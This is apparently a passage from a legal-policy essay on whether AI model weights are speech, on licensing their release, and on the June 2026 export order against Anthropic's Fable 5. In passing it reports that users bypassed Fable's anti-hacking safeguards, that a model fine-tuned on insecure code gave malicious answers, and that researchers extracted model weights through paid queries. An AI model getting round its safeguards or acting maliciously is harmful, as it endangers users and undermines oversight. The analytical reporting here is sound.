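Suppose Congress passes a better-designed statute that requires developers to get a licence before posting the weights of any model that scores above a set level on a government test. The test measures how much the model helps people without training in biology carry out the steps of making an epidemic pathogen. The licensing agency has 30 days to grant the licence or go to court. Developers may publish papers about the model and sell hosted access without a licence.

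No court has decided whether model weights are speech. If they are not, the government needs only a rational basis for requiring a licence, and it wins. If they are speech and the court considers the licence requirement content-neutral, the court applies the four-part test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case.

Clearly, Congress has the power to regulate products that companies distribute across state and national borders, and preventing epidemics is a substantial interest. The court then has to decide whether that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. The government would argue, as in *Corley*, that it cares about what the model enables people to do and that the licence does not depend on the opinions the model expresses. The developer would reply that the test grades text on a particular subject, so the rule depends on content. This reply is stronger for language models than for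 the DVD-unlocking program in *Corley*, because the danger comes from an explanation that a person reads and follows.

Assume that the government wins that argument. It must still show that the licence would prevent real harm, and the relevant harm is what this model adds to what people can already get:

$$\Delta = N(p_1 - p_0)$$

Here *N* is the number of people who seriously try to make a pathogen, *p₀* is each person's chance of success with tools that are already public, *p₁* is the chance with the new model, and *Δ* is the expected number of extra successes. Suppose 1,000 people try over ten years, and the model raises each person's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Then *Δ* is 0.4, which is a grave risk if one success could kill millions. But if a foreign model that anyone can download already gives them a 4 in 10,000 chance, *Δ* falls to 0.1.

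Nobody knows the true figures, and a judge would not calculate like this, but both sides would be arguing about *p₀* and *p₁*. Unless the judge was as deferential as Judge Richey in *Karn*, the government would need experiments that compare people using the model with people using what is already public.

The government must still show fit, which is harder because the licence also blocks the model's harmless uses. It would point out that all of them remain available through the hosted model. The developer could also train a version without the dangerous data, as the developers of the protein model ESM3 did. In a 2014 case about protests outside abortion clinics, the Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for not seriously trying less intrusive tools first. An agency that had tried only a licence would be open to the same criticism. With a narrow test and good experimental evidence, though, this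 licence would probably pass.

### The same licence under strict scrutiny

If the court decides that the licence depends on content, strict scrutiny applies. Preventing a man-made epidemic is clearly a compelling interest, so the outcome would depend on whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same goal.

The usual alternative to stopping publication in advance is punishment afterward. It works badly for model weights because a fine does not retrieve them and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. Controls on physical materials are a more serious alternative. Many people who want to make a virus would have to order synthetic DNA, and Congress could require suppliers to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences without restricting anyone's speech. To justify stopping publication, the government would have to explain why such checks are not enough, perhaps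 because some suppliers are abroad or because a capable model can help a buyer evade the checks.

The essay *Responsibility follows control* proposes much the same standard as a matter of policy. It would block a model's release only when safeguards in products and rules about their use "could not prevent a serious danger in time".

The developer would also argue that the licence does too little to justify the burden on speech. It would not stop a Chinese company from posting an equally capable model. If the statute exempted models that were already public, some of those might score as high as the one the agency had refused. Courts treat gaps like these as a sign that the government may not be serious about the danger, although they do not require it to solve the whole problem at once.

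Opponents of licensing also argue that open release makes people safer. Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter on open-weight models that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in them, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This argument is good for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. It is less persuasive for pathogens, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even when scientists know exactly which pathogen they need to target. A court could therefore uphold a licensing requirement aimed at biological dangers but reject the same requirement aimed at hacking.

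In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models. Strict scrutiny does limit that ability, but it does not rule out every licence. Even Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at language models, writes in Lawfare that AI systems are not "beyond regulation". The licence in this example would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a licence for every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have very little, because training compute is a poor guide to danger.

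A developer can also argue that refusing a licence is a prior restraint, so the government must meet Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case as well as strict scrutiny. If a court agreed, even the narrow licence would probably fail, because the government could show a serious risk of an epidemic but not that publication would surely and immediately cause one.

### Deference on national security

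The proof a court demands depends partly on how far it trusts the government's predictions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach two foreign groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The State Department had designated both as terrorist organisations, and a federal statute makes it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice.

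The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and needed only intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard because the plaintiffs wanted to communicate a message. The government still won, six to three. The majority accepted the judgement of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful training helps terrorist groups, by freeing resources for violence and making the groups look legitimate. It did not require proof that the plaintiffs' training would lead to an attack. Justice Breyer, dissenting, objected that the government had offered no real evidence for its theory.

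The Supreme Court showed similar deference in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It gave substantial respect to the government's "informed judgment" about Chinese data collection, although TikTok said that China was unlikely to use the app that way. It also refused to second-guess Congress over milder options, such as limits on sharing data. A lower court had upheld the same law a month earlier, assuming that strict scrutiny applied. The level of scrutiny matters less when judges defer this much on the facts.

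*Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok* would both help a government defend a release licence, but neither involved a closely similar restriction. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court stressed that the statute covered only speech coordinated with a foreign terrorist group or directed to it. The Court said that a ban on independent speech might well be unconstitutional even if the speech benefited terrorists. Posting weights for everyone looks more like independent speech than like training a particular group. In *TikTok*, Congress was worried about a foreign government's control of a company, which is not a concern when an American laboratory posts its own model.

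Congress had also passed a specific law in both cases. It had not done so in the Pentagon Papers case, and the administration's warnings did not persuade the Court. BIS would therefore be in a weaker position if it restricted open weights through its own regulation than if Congress had studied the danger and voted to require a licence.

### Mark and Scher on model licensing

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher give the fullest defence of licensing. Mark wrote most of their paper as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supervised by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. They propose "approval regulation", in which a developer must show that a model is safe before training it, selling access to it or releasing its weights. They base this on the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors.

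They expect courts to accept such a system even if AI models are speech. In their view, safety tests look for dangerous behaviour and do not censor opinions, so a court might well consider them content-neutral. If it does not, they think the government could still defend the system under strict scrutiny by naming the risks precisely, and they suggest the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as templates. They also point to courts that have upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In one case, an engineer who took nuclear plant simulation software abroad was indicted for exporting it. The engineer argued that code was speech, but the judge refused to dismiss the indictment.

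Those who claim neutrality acknowledge a problem with the claim. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. If training has such side effects, a developer could argue that the changes it made to pass a safety test also altered the model's answers about politics.

Their use of *Humanitarian Law Project* is less convincing. They argue that open release would give dangerous people resources, as training did for the terrorist groups in that case, and that the decision therefore lets the government act on speculative future harms. They do not address the Court's distinction between speech coordinated with a terrorist group and independent speech. The case also arose under a criminal statute that did not require anyone to get a licence before speaking.

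They also think that safeguards like *Freedman*'s would be enough to make licensing lawful. Brennan's footnote suggests that this is too optimistic. If a model is protected speech, refusing a license suppresses it for as long as the danger lasts, and it is hard to see why the government should need less proof than it needed against a newspaper. The park-permit decision, which they cite to show that a neutral system could do without those safeguards, is a poor guide because a group that is refused a park on one day can apply for the next.

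Mark and Scher think that only Congress can create this system. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and they find no existing statute clear enough. Their argument is persuasive for a licence that covers release inside the United States but less certain for exports, because BIS put weights on its control list in 2025 under the 2018 statute. Nobody challenged that rule in court before BIS rescinded it.

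Mark and Scher also worry that rulemaking is too slow. An important regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review before the agency proposes it, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in review before it becomes final. Together, these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. A danger threshold could be out of date by then. They suggest that Congress exempt the agency from some of these steps. But an agency that skips public comment gathers less of the evidence that the licence would need to survive a First Amendment challenge.

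On its web page, the institute describes *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) as a "starting point for future work" in an area outside the team's expertise. That description is fair, because the paper identifies the right legal questions but its claims about licensing are more confident than the precedents justify.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher are more cautious about a second proposal, to classify AI research so that discoveries with dangerous uses stay secret. A President can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which does not include a private laboratory's new training method. To cover such research, Congress would have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, with its own version of "restricted data".

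Mark and Scher accept that blocking publication in advance would be a classic prior restraint and that the government would need hard evidence to meet Justice Stewart's test. A secrecy label would not be enough, since the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers printed them. Nuclear officials could point to the damage the bomb had done, but Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

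The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. Congress could describe the design of atomic weapons in a few words, and that knowledge had few civilian uses. A method that makes training cheaper helps a model that reads X-rays as much as one that writes malware, and no obvious definition would separate the two uses. Warren also relied on the rarity of the knowledge, since only five countries had a hydrogen bomb. Researchers in many countries work on similar AI methods, so a method kept secret in California may already have been presented at a conference in Beijing.

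Still, withholding a single result can matter. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Warren similarly thought the hydrogen bomb article could give another country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

The physicists acted voluntarily, however, and a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why a voluntary system was not enough. In the 1980s, some cryptographers agreed to send their papers to the National Security Agency for comment before publication. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so classification would mostly affect universities and companies that publish openly, and they have the strongest claim to be engaged in speech.

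The government already restrains some private research. Under a 1951 law, it can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, and several thousand such orders are in force. Those orders apply to people who chose to seek a patent, while a classification law would also bind researchers who had not applied to the government for anything.

### Safeguards whether or not weights are speech

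Nobody knows whether courts will treat model weights as speech, so Congress could write a licensing law designed for either outcome. Vagle recommends doing this by including First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights.

A statute with protections modelled on these precedents might define the dangerous ability and the test for it. If the agency missed a short deadline, the developer could publish. To refuse a licence, the agency would have to go to court and prove the danger, and the judge could hear sensitive evidence in private. If weights turned out to be speech, the government would have a law that a court might uphold, and would avoid the fate of the encryption rules. Otherwise, it would have lost some time and some cases.

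People who fear a catastrophe would object most to the deadline. A film that slips past the censor does limited damage, but nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is published, and testers may need more than a month to discover what it can do. *Freedman* gives the government some time, because it allows a brief restraint to preserve the status quo until a court rules. The statute could also start the review period only when the developer hands over the finished model for testing. A long or renewable delay would be hard to defend, because a model released eight months late may have lost most of its value.

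By providing such safeguards, the government seems to run little risk of conceding that weights are speech. Pilots and doctors can get hearings before they lose their licences, and this doesn't imply that flying a plane is speech.

Opponents of licensing object that fair procedures could make an unconstitutional ban look respectable. They can cite Brennan's footnote, and they are right that procedure alone would not save a licensing requirement based on weak evidence. But weak evidence would be exposed sooner if the government had to prove the danger in court than if officials could refuse a licence without justifying the refusal to a judge.

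Judges would then have to decide technical disputes about what a model can do. Warren faced this problem with an article about the hydrogen bomb. He considered appointing a panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions. He noted that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" had already reached opposite conclusions. A statute with a specific test and threshold would give a judge a narrower question than Warren faced, although experts would still disagree about whether the test measures the danger.

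## Use of a hosted model and the answers it gives

Requiring a licence to post weights would directly affect few people, because few people hold the weights of a frontier model. Most users send prompts to a company's servers and read the answers. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Claude Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to shorten a contract. The weights stay in Virginia, the lawyer uses the model as a service, and a page of text crosses the border. Export law requires a licence only for an export, so an official who wants to stop the lawyer has to decide whether the export is the weights, the service or the text.

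Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on the weights, on certain answers and on the service because each restricts different people. A control on the weights restricts Anthropic's foreign engineers, but not a foreign lawyer who uses the model to shorten a contract. A control on certain answers affects only the users who ask for them. A control on the service, which the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026, shuts out every foreign user, including the lawyer.

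### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

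The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein reports it, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments.

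Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a general way around them.

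In both accounts, someone had got past a safeguard, so the dispute was about how much this mattered. Anthropic added that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, and that withdrawing a model over one would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic is right about the consequence, but a gap that is tolerable in a weak model may not be in a strong one. Outsiders could not tell whether this gap was tolerable, because the government gave no details when it acted, even to Anthropic.

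On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published, they also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Commerce could hardly have drawn up a similar list for a consumer product. This stage most resembled ordinary export licensing because permission depended on who the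 recipients were.

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He attributed the change to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". Diversion occurs when an item sent to one recipient ends up with another.

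### The authorities in the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

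Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second choice odd, because the section concerns a short list of countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. The risk of diversion partly answers this objection, since a file sent to Canada can be forwarded to Beijing, and BIS may therefore sometimes have good reason to restrict an export to Canada. But Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use, and it is hard to describe every prompt from every foreigner as "specific exports". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter unprecedented.

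The interim-controls provision raises a procedural problem. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 to require before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need it. That may settle the question for section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could also use section 4817.

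Commerce also treated the AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, which according to Mayer Brown it had never done before. The regulatory definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, when the word almost certainly did not mean chatbots. Technology also has to be information for making or using some other controlled item, and Lutnick did not name one.

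Even if Commerce could overcome all these objections, both provisions would still apply only to exports and related transfers. An is-informed letter can require a licence for an export, but it cannot change what counts as an export.

### Whether a prompt causes a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". Under the deemed-export rule, it also includes releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange such technology or code in speech or writing.

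The lawyer in Toronto is abroad, so the deemed-export rule does not apply and the government has to show that an item left the country. That is difficult because BIS said in several advisory opinions that a company exports nothing when it hosts software on a US server and lets people abroad use it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this holds only if the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown dates the opinions to 2009, 2011 and 2014 and notes that they were still on BIS's website when the order arrived. BIS can change its position, but companies had built their businesses on this advice, and a court would expect BIS to acknowledge and explain the change.

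When a Canadian lawyer living in Boston prompts Fable, the question is whether that counts as a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that prompting Fable is not a release, because users never see its weights, architecture or source code. It relies on the rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted the current definitions. BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one either. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a law firm's note on the rule, likewise says that an inspection must actually reveal the technology to count as a release. According to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, the State Department had treated theoretical access as an export under the ITAR, but adopted a position similar to BIS's in September 2016.

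The point about potential access is less useful to Anthropic's customers than the essay suggests. It protects a company whose foreign visitor could have opened a filing cabinet but didn't, whereas a Fable user does use the model. Customers can better argue from the word "reveals" that using the model does not reveal its weights. Someone who orders a part from a machine shop likewise benefits from the shop's milling machine without seeing the drawings for it.

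The essay also compares a hosted model to object code. An expert can, with effort, reconstruct something like source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. If the chance of reverse engineering doesn't matter there, it is hard to see why it should matter for a hosted model, which gives the user much less to work with. This is a good argument for the lawyer in Boston, but it doesn't help the one in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

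The government might instead use the rules on "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. A person who knowingly passes on a key that unlocks controlled software needs the same permission as for the software itself, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) clarified that software includes object code for this purpose. A Fable login resembles a password, but it only lets the customer send prompts, not open the weight file. The rule would matter if an engineer gave a foreign colleague the password to the server where the weights are stored.

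The Harvard essay argues convincingly that ordinary use of a hosted model does not release its weights or code. But it goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic might have a "plausible out" in the exclusion for published software. Anthropic had not published Fable in the sense relevant to that exclusion, because the millions of people who could use the model could not obtain it.

### Distillation

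Commerce's best reply is that a user can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, the user sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights but can do many of the same things. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to argue in court that the danger is slight.

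The regulation gives this argument some support, because a release can occur through "visual *or other* inspection". The government could argue that systematic questioning inspects a model, much as an engineer tests a sealed device by sending it signals and recording the output. The answers can also help produce a rival model, so they somewhat resemble production technology.

But the argument proves much less than the June order needed. Suppose a laboratory wants a million answers. A lawyer who sends 50 prompts a day would take about 55 years to collect them:

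$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{50 \times 365} \approx 55$$

If distillation amounts to a release, the release happens when somebody collects answers on that scale, not when a customer asks the model to shorten a contract. A rule against bulk querying, or a duty to look for coordinated accounts, would address distillation without affecting nearly every customer. The order also came in response to a bypass of safeguards, which is a separate concern because a hacker doesn't need to copy the model to get it to find a flaw.

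Distillation is also hard to call a transfer of Fable because the laboratory receives only text answers and makes the new weights itself, with its own code and chips. A court would have to treat the ability to do something as the controlled item. The EAR do not treat people's abilities that way. An American chess coach who trains a foreign player passes on a great deal of ability, but nobody would say that the coach has exported a controlled item.

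Prompting can occasionally reveal a model's weights. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models through ordinary paid queries, for less than $20. They used features of the service that let them calculate exact scores for possible next words, and OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards. If those weights had been controlled technology and the researchers had been foreign, the recovery would have come close to the regulatory definition of a release. Ordinary use falls far short of that definition because it doesn't involve this kind of extraction.

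### An answer as controlled technology

BIS's old opinions on hosted software come with the condition that users abroad must not receive controlled technology, but a model's answer might itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein raised this possibility in June, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had already made the case at length. The definitions in the EAR and the ITAR depend on what information is for, regardless of whether a person or a model produced it.

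The Law Reform Institute tested whether models give out controlled information. Working with an expert who had done ITAR classification work for the State Department, it asked direct questions of models from four leading US developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military item. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows only that they looked like controlled data to an expert. Whether the answers were correct matters legally, because wrong information is not necessary for making anything.

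An invented example shows how the theory applies. Imagine that the Commerce Control List covered coffee roasters that hold their temperature to within 0.1 °C, along with the technology required to make them, and that exports of either to Brazil needed a licence. A Brazilian company has a roaster that drifts by half a degree. Its controller sets the power of the heater by a standard formula:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

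Here *u* is the heater's power and *e* is the gap between the temperature the company wants and the actual temperature. The engineer must choose the three constants *K*, which set how strongly the heater reacts to the present gap, to past gaps and to how fast the gap is changing.

If the company asks a hosted model why coffee beans darken, the answer does not help anyone make a roaster, so it is not technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* leaves such information outside the EAR. If the company asks for the formula, the answer is technology, but textbooks have published it. Then the company uploads its temperature readings, and the model works out three constants that hold the roaster to within 0.08 °C. On this theory, the model's provider has exported controlled technology to Brazil, because the constants are unpublished and bring the machine up to the controlled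 standard.

That conclusion seems right, because a consulting engineer in Ohio who emailed the same three numbers would need a licence. It would be strange if the provider could avoid the rule by having a machine do the calculation. The Just Security article argues that the provider is the exporter because it controls whether the answer goes out. It adds that civil liability is strict, so a provider could be liable even when a user has tricked the model.

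The provider could not easily claim that the answer was published, because an answer to one customer is not available to the public, even if the model may be. A model can also combine published facts into something that no publication contains. Judge Warren worried about combining published facts in this way in the hydrogen bomb case. A provider might argue instead that the answer is speech, but courts have not settled whether it is.

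The practical difficulty is that the three numbers did not exist until the company asked for them. An exporter normally classifies an item, checks the destination and the customer, and applies for a licence if it needs one. A model's provider has a few seconds to do this, and the customer may have lied about their location. The Harvard essay turns this into a legal objection, arguing that if potential access to technology is not a release, then access to a model that might produce some technology cannot be one either.

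This is a sound objection to treating the whole service as an export, but not to controlling individual answers. The engineer in Ohio also produces information that did not exist until a client asked, and the rule on oral and written exchanges covers it. The engineer, however, understands the answer, probably knows the client and can decline to reply. A provider has to rely on filters. Suppose a model gives a billion answers a day and one in a million contains controlled technology. A filter that catches 99% of those, and wrongly blocks one harmless answer in a thousand, gives these results:

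| | Answers a day | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing controlled technology | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1 billion | about 1 million | about 999 million |

Even with a very good filter, the provider would still have ten possible violations a day and a million annoyed customers. The Just Security article therefore recommends that officials focus on the most sensitive subjects rather than demand perfect compliance, and that they consider whether foreign models already give the same answers. It gives a more optimistic assessment of a laboratory's own foreign staff, who may use unreleased models with weaker safeguards, because the laboratory knows who they are and can log what they ask, as universities and defence contractors already do with controlled research.

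Rozenshtein identifies an argument for banning the whole service because of dangerous answers: if filters do not work, the government could say that it can stop the few answers it may control only by stopping them all. That argument depends on the facts that Anthropic and the government disputed. Mayer Brown similarly suggests a narrow reading of the order, in which BIS was worried about the models' offensive abilities and was not claiming power over AI models in general. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

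A better-drafted control would specify the kinds of answer that need a licence. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could publish technical criteria in its temporary classification series, 0Y521. Every developer would then know what the government was worried about. A temporary entry would still apply only to exports, so it could cover answers and weights but would not make remote use an export.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

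Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company and Anthropic customer, sued over the order, though Anthropic did not. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built it on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

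Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 export statute, the emergency powers law IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the executive branch needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question as important as how to regulate AI. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument.

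The claim under the 2018 statute was the strongest because it raised the question of whether remote use is an export. Legion's Canadian developers were outside the United States, so the object-code exclusion could not help them, but BIS's opinions on hosted software could. The IEEPA claim relied on the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials. It would have mattered only if the government had invoked emergency powers, which Lutnick had not done. The Administrative Procedure Act claim was limited by Congress's exemption for export control decisions, so Legion would have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers.

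No ruling on these arguments has been reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left no order for a judge to set aside, and courts usually dismiss such a case as moot. They sometimes make an exception when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Legion would have had some evidence of that. S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee in July that developers who stay out of the voluntary scheme have now seen that BIS can restrict their models.

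The government therefore gave up the order without losing the legal argument behind it. A developer that receives a similar letter can cite BIS's old opinions and some good commentary in its favor, but no court judgment. It may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because a lawsuit could easily last longer than 18 days.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would settle much of this dispute by letting BIS license remote access as well as exports, and punish people who provide that access without permission.

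Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mostly talk about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which endorsed the bill two days after Legion sued, describes it as closing a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, is broader. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to any item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

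Weights on a server in Virginia are such an item unless the developer has published them. If renting a chip over the internet counts as access to the chip, sending prompts to a model probably counts as access to its weights. So the bill would probably have authorised something like the June order. The bill would have covered the Canadian lawyer in Boston as well as the one in Toronto, and it has no exclusion for object code. Commerce would have to keep certain congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

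Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is reasonable evidence of what the House believed, but BIS's own opinions are better evidence of whether it has the power. Courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, because legislators sometimes vote for a law only to remove doubt.

The House bill stalled in the Senate. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the previous December, and it went to the Banking Committee. The House bill was then referred to the same committee, the latest step listed in PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*.

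### Remote access under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and that it covers remote access to advanced "chips and servers". "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

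The rule avoids the question of whether remote use is an export because BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which do cross a border. The requirement applies when a data centre supplies more than a threshold amount of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster explains that operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among data centres that function as one. According to the firm, the requirement also applies if a data centre abroad takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

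This is legally much safer than the June order, because BIS has clear power over chip exports and has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. If BIS controlled weights again, it could use the same method for weights that a US company sends to a data centre in Japan, making the licence depend on who may send prompts. The method would not work for a model that stays in Virginia, because nothing that BIS could attach a condition to leaves the country.

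The rule therefore does not cover hosted models as such. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The rule is aimed at companies that rent out chips, but it may still affect some providers that run models on controlled chips abroad. BIS could argue that such a provider was supplying computing power to its Chinese-owned customers if their prompts together kept the equivalent of about 760 H100s busy. A provider that answers the same prompts from a data centre in the United States does not need a licence under the rule.

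## Training code, methods and research papers

A company can keep a model's weights on a US server and still reveal much of what went into making them. Its researchers publish papers, post code and explain their methods to new colleagues, some of whom are foreign nationals. All of this helps recipients build a working model, but some of it helps much more than the rest.

### From a paper to a checkpoint

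Suppose a laboratory trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the training takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 7 \times 10^{7}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

At 2 dollars an hour, the rent comes to about 140 million dollars. What the laboratory shares determines how much of this someone who wants the same model can save.

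| What the recipient has | What they must still supply | Chip time left to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Code, settings, data, and engineers who can fill the gaps | All of it, plus failed attempts |
| Architecture description | Training code, settings and data | All of it, plus failed attempts |
| Training script | Settings and data | All of it, plus some failed attempts |
| Script, settings and data recipe | The data, and staff to run the chips | All of it |
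| Checkpoint saved 90% of the way through | The rest of the training, if they want it | 10% at most |
| Adapter (a small file of extra weights) | The original model | Almost none |

Methods spread quickly through papers. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, but it did not release the training code or data. Within days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the same approach to teach a small open model to solve arithmetic puzzles for less than $30.

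Building a rival to R1 required a much stronger starting model. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and estimated that training V3 took about $5.6 million of chip time, excluding earlier experiments. In September 2025 it reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, about 5% as much. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, so the R1 paper supplied much of what other laboratories lacked.

A training script's output depends on how many chips run it and for how long. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy posted nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot for around 100 dollars. Changing one setting makes the model larger and more expensive to train. BIS's former entry for model weights, 4E091, used a threshold based on the number of operations in training. Such a threshold cannot apply to a script, because a script has no operation count until somebody runs it.

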